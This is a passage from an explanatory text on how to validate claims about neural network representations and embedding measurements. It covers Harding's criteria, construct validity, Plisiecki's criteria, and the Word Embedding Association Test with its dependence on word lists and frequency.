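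Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that rival explanations were common even in networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate. Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and several different algorithms could match its internal workings. For example, a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on but not both, or it might check for either "left on, right off" or "left off, right on". Both methods give the same answers. An explanation of a network therefore needs tests against alternatives as well as a good fit.

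### When a vector can be wrong

Harding's three criteria for representation are that the vectors carry information about a property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the vectors could misrepresent the property.

To test the last one, Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its vector for "waltzes" misrepresents the word as a verb. Researchers could shift the vector until their probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing its other properties. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the explanation gains support. If the probability doesn't change, the error lay elsewhere.

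Some papers do not require this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain a system's behaviour on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for deciding whether a model has beliefs. Both keep criteria close to information and use. The correction test is still worth running, because researchers must say in advance what would count as an error.

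In the example, that standard comes from grammar. The researchers know from grammar, not from the vector, that "waltzes" is a noun. Landau and Keren argue that if content depends on function, as in the teleosemantic reply to the disjunction problem, researchers who make a claim about representation also have to trace how later parts of the system use the state and how it contributes to success and failure at a task.

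### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

Many researchers use embeddings to study people rather than models, and give the resulting scores names such as "similarity" or "bias". These names refer to constructs, which are concepts that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of income as a measure of socioeconomic status, which understates the status of an artist with great wealth but little income.

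Reliability, as distinct from validity, is whether a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. A statistical model of teaching quality scored one New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Word embeddings have the same problem if a word's nearest neighbours change when the model is retrained with a new random seed.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. The questions below apply them to cosine as a measure of similarity in meaning.

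| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do they cover everything that belongs to similarity in meaning, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with measures that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they also pick up something else, such as word frequency? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that played no part in making them? |
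| Hypothesis validity | Do they support well-founded hypotheses about meaning? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people when others act on the scores? |

A measure can pass some tests of validity and fail others. Static embeddings agree fairly well with human ratings of similarity, which is evidence of convergent validity. But they also give high scores to words that are only related, such as "clothes" and "closet", which is a failure of discriminant validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security. Two embeddings may agree because both are based on co-occurrences, just as two programs for predicting crime may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes.

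An American health-care program chose patients by their expected costs as a stand-in for their needs. Only 18% of the patients it picked were Black. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Similarly, an embedding trained on the web gives the most weight to the people who write the most, and anyone who treats it as a standard for everyone may judge other people's usage deficient.

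A measure may fail one of these tests because researchers measured the concept badly or because they defined it badly, as *Position* (2025) notes of failed predictions. For "similarity in meaning", the definition is often the weaker part.

### Good predictions and good measurements

Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that embeddings can be excellent for prediction and still be poor scientific instruments. A model that sorts reviews into good and bad can use any signal that helps, including punctuation. A researcher who wants to measure what people mean by "freedom" needs to know that the score does not depend on punctuation.

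Plisiecki proposes four criteria, with a possible test for each. Distances and directions should be easy to interpret and remain stable when researchers resample the corpus. Researchers should be able to trace a direction back to language, so that people who see only its nearest words agree on what it stands for. The vectors should depend more on meaning than on surface form. To test this, researchers would divide the similarity of strings that differ only in surface form by the similarity of strings that look alike but differ in meaning. If "colour" and "color" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and "form" and "from" have a similarity of 0.3, the ratio is 3. If the similarity of "form" and "from" were 0.8, the ratio would be only about 1.1.

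The last criterion is whether the vectors fit how people organize concepts. Psychologists have found that people name and learn categories most easily at a middle level, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Plisiecki suggests checking whether the vectors match people's judgments of typical examples best at that level, but would not let this criterion override reliability.

By these criteria, static embeddings are often better research tools than the contextual embeddings that replaced them. Static embeddings mix a word's senses together, but they are easy to inspect and contain less information about capital letters, punctuation and position. The criteria are still proposals, and no embedding has yet passed a full set of tests based on them.

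Plisiecki's example of weak measurement comes from psychology, where questionnaires with different names sometimes measure the same trait, and questionnaires with the same name sometimes measure different traits. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata looked for such cases among 459 scales, using cosines between the questions and the names of traits. The results looked plausible, but Plisiecki describes the cut-off between "same" and "different" as "largely arbitrary". Two scales with a similarity score of 0.75 would count as duplicates under a cut-off of 0.7 but as distinct under one of 0.8. Justifying a cut-off would need outside evidence, such as whether people who score high on one scale also score high on the other.

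### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the best-known measurement made with word vectors, shows how these standards work in practice. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), adapting a psychological test in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two buttons. People are quicker when flowers share a button with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairing is reversed. The WEAT replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

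It takes two lists of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w) = mean cosine with pleasant words − mean cosine with unpleasant words

The effect size is then

d = (mean s of flowers − mean s of insects) / standard deviation of s over all the targets

Suppose s is 0.20 for "rose", 0.10 for "daisy", 0 for "moth" and −0.10 for "wasp". The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.112, gives a d of about 1.79. The largest possible d is 2.

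*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016 draft) used GloVe vectors trained on web text, with 25 words in each list, and found every bias it looked for. The effect size d for flowers and insects was 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on 32 people. For European American and African American names, it was 1.41 in the vectors and 1.17 in people, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words.

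The draft itself rules out comparing the numbers in these pairs directly. In the human test, d depends on variation in reaction times, while in WEAT it depends on variation between words. d also doesn't measure how strong the associations are. If every s in the example were a hundredth as large, d would still be 1.79. The score is also relative, so it would be positive even if flowers *and* insects were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, as long as flowers were more so.

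### Word choice and frequency

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed how easily the choice of words can change the result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman", with an effect size d of 2 each time. When each target list has only one word, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in association, unless the two words tie.

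They also proved that the test depends on word frequency, because more frequent words tend to have longer vectors and cosine divides by length. Suppose the vector for "door" has a length of 4 and is equally associated with two attribute words, with a dot product of 6 for each. If the attribute vectors have lengths of 3 and 4, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/16 = 0.375, so "door" seems closer to the rarer attribute. If the vector for "curtain" also has a length of 4 but a dot product of 3 with each attribute, its cosines are 0.25 and about 0.19. The gap is larger for "door", so the test shows a bias even though each word is equally associated with both attributes.

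In 2022, Francisco Valentini and colleagues tested how word frequency affects gender scores by training embeddings on randomly shuffled text. Shuffling destroys the real associations between words but keeps their frequencies the same. Gender scores based on cosines still varied with frequency, and frequent words tended to score as male. A score based directly on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency. Shuffled text is a good control because any pattern that remains cannot come from what people wrote about men and women.

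The original test can be reasonably defended. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their lists from earlier psychological studies instead of choosing words that produced the desired result, and long lists reduce the influence of any one word. Ethayarajh and colleagues grant that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora, but they are less confident about lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Frequency especially needs checking in the test of names, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the corpus. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that many later studies used short lists and had no neutral words for comparison.

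The associations also match data from outside the vectors. Arseniev-Koehler cites work by Nikhil Garg and colleagues in which the gender associations of occupations correlated at around 0.9 with the share of women in those jobs in census data. Frequency alone is unlikely to produce such a close match.

### Three readings of a positive score

An effect size (d) of 1.50 for flowers and insects might be a finding about the corpus, that the contexts of flower words resemble those of pleasant words more than the contexts of insect words do. The evidence supports this well if the result holds with other word lists, in new training runs and after a check for word frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared vectors directly with their corpus and found that word2vec did not, on average, make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but did exaggerate the gender association of stereotyped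 words such as "nurse".

Researchers could also test a claim by retraining on an edited corpus. For example, they could remove passages that link flowers with pleasant things, train again with several seeds, and compare the result with the effect of removing the same amount of text at random. If the score falls much further than it does after random removal, those passages helped produce it. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing such biases to their sources. A score that does not fall is harder to interpret because other words may carry the same association. The months, for instance, still formed a loop after sentences containing two months were removed.

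The score might instead measure a community's attitudes. This reading needs more evidence than the first, though the match with the human tests gives it some support. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues say that their web text does not represent any one population and that they cannot observe differences between its writers. People also write about prejudice to report or condemn it. The closeness of "nurse" to "woman" may reflect who works as a nurse rather than what anyone thinks of nurses. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT mixes openly stated attitudes with unstated ones, so it measures neither properly.

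To support a claim about attitudes, researchers would need text from known groups and a separate measure of the same people's attitudes. The claim would fail if the embedding scores did not follow the measured differences between groups. A claim about how a system built on the vectors will behave needs its own test. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that scores like WEAT's are a poor guide to bias in applications.

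On the third reading, the score shows what the words mean. Bryson (2016), describing the draft, wrote that meaning "really is no more or less than how a word is used", and that even gut reactions are part of a word's meaning "if we define meaning this way". Under that definition, any association in use automatically counts as part of meaning, so a high score cannot be evidence for the definition. Bryson later called the published paper more accurate than the draft. The published abstract makes the narrower claim that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

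Ordinary judgments about meaning count against the third reading. Someone who says "wasps are delightful" has an unusual opinion of wasps but has not misunderstood the word. The test of names is a more serious case. If a name's closeness to unpleasant words were part of its meaning, a person who did not share the prejudice would be mistaken about English.
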